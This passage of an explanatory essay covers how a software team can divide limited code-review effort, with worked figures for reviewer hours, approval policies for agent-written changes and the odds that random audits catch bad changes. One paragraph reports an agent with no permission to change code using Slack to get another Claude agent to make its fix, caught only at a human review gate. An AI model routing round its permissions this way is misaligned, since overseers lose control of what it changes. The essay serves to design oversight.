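Ana's team could give the lockfile a code owner. This is easy to set up and makes one group responsible, but it treats every change to a file alike. *Agentic codeowners* (zakariasson, 2026) describes a team where a safe change across 50 files had the same review requirements as a three-line change to critical code. Low-risk changes waited in queues, and high-risk ones got too little review because the owners had too many pull requests. That team built a system that approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to a suitable reviewer.

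A team can also assign review by combining file paths with risk estimates. In Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each path, and a rule can also depend on a classifier's output. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. The service reads the policy from the project's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

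A rule that requires one person may add no independent review, because the author can count as that person. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't itself start a Code Review, so Claude could approve an unreviewed change. Anthropic suggests, for example, requiring two people for billing code and one for test data once Code Review has passed. After the xz attack, a stricter rule for test data might make sense in projects that include it in their builds.

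Requiring independent approval of every agent-written change would close the gap left when operators approve their own requests. Clinton describes an incident that shows why a separate person can be useful. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigated outages at Anthropic, and had no permission to change code, used Slack to ask another Claude agent to make its fix. Someone caught the fix at a human review gate. But if agents open 60 pull requests a week and each takes a second person ten minutes, approvals take ten hours a week. Many teams would probably have to reserve this rule for sensitive files.

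Reordering files takes almost no effort. Bagirov and colleagues compared alphabetical order with putting the files with the most changed lines first. On a scale where 1 means a file with comments always comes first, alphabetical order scored 0.538 and the size order 0.560. The benefit could be larger in practice, because the reviewers in the data had seen alphabetical lists and may have commented more on the files at the top. For Ana's pull request, though, the size order would put the 610-line lockfile first and the four-line workflow file last. Ordering the files by possible harm would serve Chloe better, although one of them would still come last.

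Splitting a large change gives reviewers less to read at once. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. But splitting takes authors time, and a reviewer who sees one piece may not understand the whole. If a team also fast-tracks small changes, it should count related pull requests together, because a 600-line change split into 15 pieces could pass through the fast track without anyone considering the combined effect.

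### Dividing 20 reviewer hours

The choice between these options depends on how much harm each hour of review prevents. Suppose Ana's team has 20 reviewer hours a week to divide among four kinds of change. Here, a bad change is a faulty one that automated checks missed, and harm is measured in hours of repair work.

| Kind of change | Bad changes per week | Harm from each | Expected harm per week | Share people would catch | Hours to review them all | Harm prevented per reviewer hour |
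|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 3 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 | 0.75 |
| Tests | 4 | 4 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 1.0 |
| Workflow and build files | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 60% | 4 | 4.5 |
| Dependency updates | 0.2 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 2 | 3.0 |

The last column is expected harm times the share people would catch, divided by the hours. For workflow and build files, this is 30 × 0.6 ÷ 4 = 4.5.

If the team follows habit and spends all 20 hours on source code, it prevents 15 hours of harm a week. If it instead starts with the highest figure in the last column and works down, it spends four hours on workflow and build files, two on dependency updates, eight on tests and the remaining six on source code. This prevents 18 + 6 + 8 + 4.5 = 36.5 hours of harm, more than twice as much.

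The figures for dependency updates assume that reviewers look at a short summary of the packages that changed. If they read the raw lockfiles instead, they might need ten hours and catch only 5% of the bad updates. Each hour would then prevent 0.15 hours of harm, and dependency updates would drop to the bottom of the list. The possibility of serious harm is therefore not enough reason to have people read a file. When reading rarely catches the problem, automated lockfile checks and waiting periods are a better use of the team's effort.

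The result depends heavily on guesses. If a bad source change caused 20 hours of harm instead of ten, reviewing source code would prevent 1.5 hours of harm per reviewer hour, more than reviewing tests would. The same method would then assign 14 hours to source code and none to tests. Real teams can't estimate these quantities precisely, especially for faults that nobody has noticed.

The calculation also treats every hour spent on one kind of change as equally useful. But a reviewer can start with the changes that look most dangerous, so the first hour on tests is probably worth more than the eighth, which is a reason to give each kind of change some time. The example leaves out what colleagues learn from reading each other's code. Counting that would favour spending more time on source code.

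### Random audits

If a team decides not to review some kind of change, it needs a way to find out whether that was a mistake. It can pick some of those changes at random and have a person examine them closely. Because the choice is random, neither a developer nor a coding agent can predict which changes someone will read.

Suppose ten bad changes are among those that would otherwise go unread, and the team audits each change with a probability of 10%. The chance that an audit misses any one bad change is 0.9, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is:

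1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%

To raise this to 95%, the team would have to audit about 26% of changes.

Auditors catch a bad change only if they sample it and notice the fault. If they sample 10% of changes and notice half of the faults they look at, the chance of catching any one bad change is 5%. The chance of catching at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the faults are in raw lockfiles and auditors notice only 5% of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 5%. Even auditors who noticed every fault they looked at would catch only one of the ten on average, leaving nine in the codebase.

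Random audits are therefore better for measuring a zone than for protecting it. They can find faults that haven't led to a reversal or an incident, so they are a useful addition to the figures that Anthropic and Meta track. But small samples leave a lot of doubt. If a team audits 50 changes and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad changes could still be almost 6%, even if its auditors notice every fault. At 20 minutes each, those 50 audits would take nearly 17 hours.

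According to Clinton, Anthropic's security team logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Weighting makes each audit more likely to find a serious fault, but it depends on an estimate of risk. If tests or lockfiles are wrongly rated as harmless, auditors will rarely see them, so at least part of the sample should be chosen without using the estimate.

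The team also tries to get malicious changes past its new AI reviewers before relying on them. A company could test its human auditors similarly by planting harmless faults in the changes they examine and removing the faults before release. The share of planted faults that the auditors found would help the company judge whether a clean audit meant the changes were sound.
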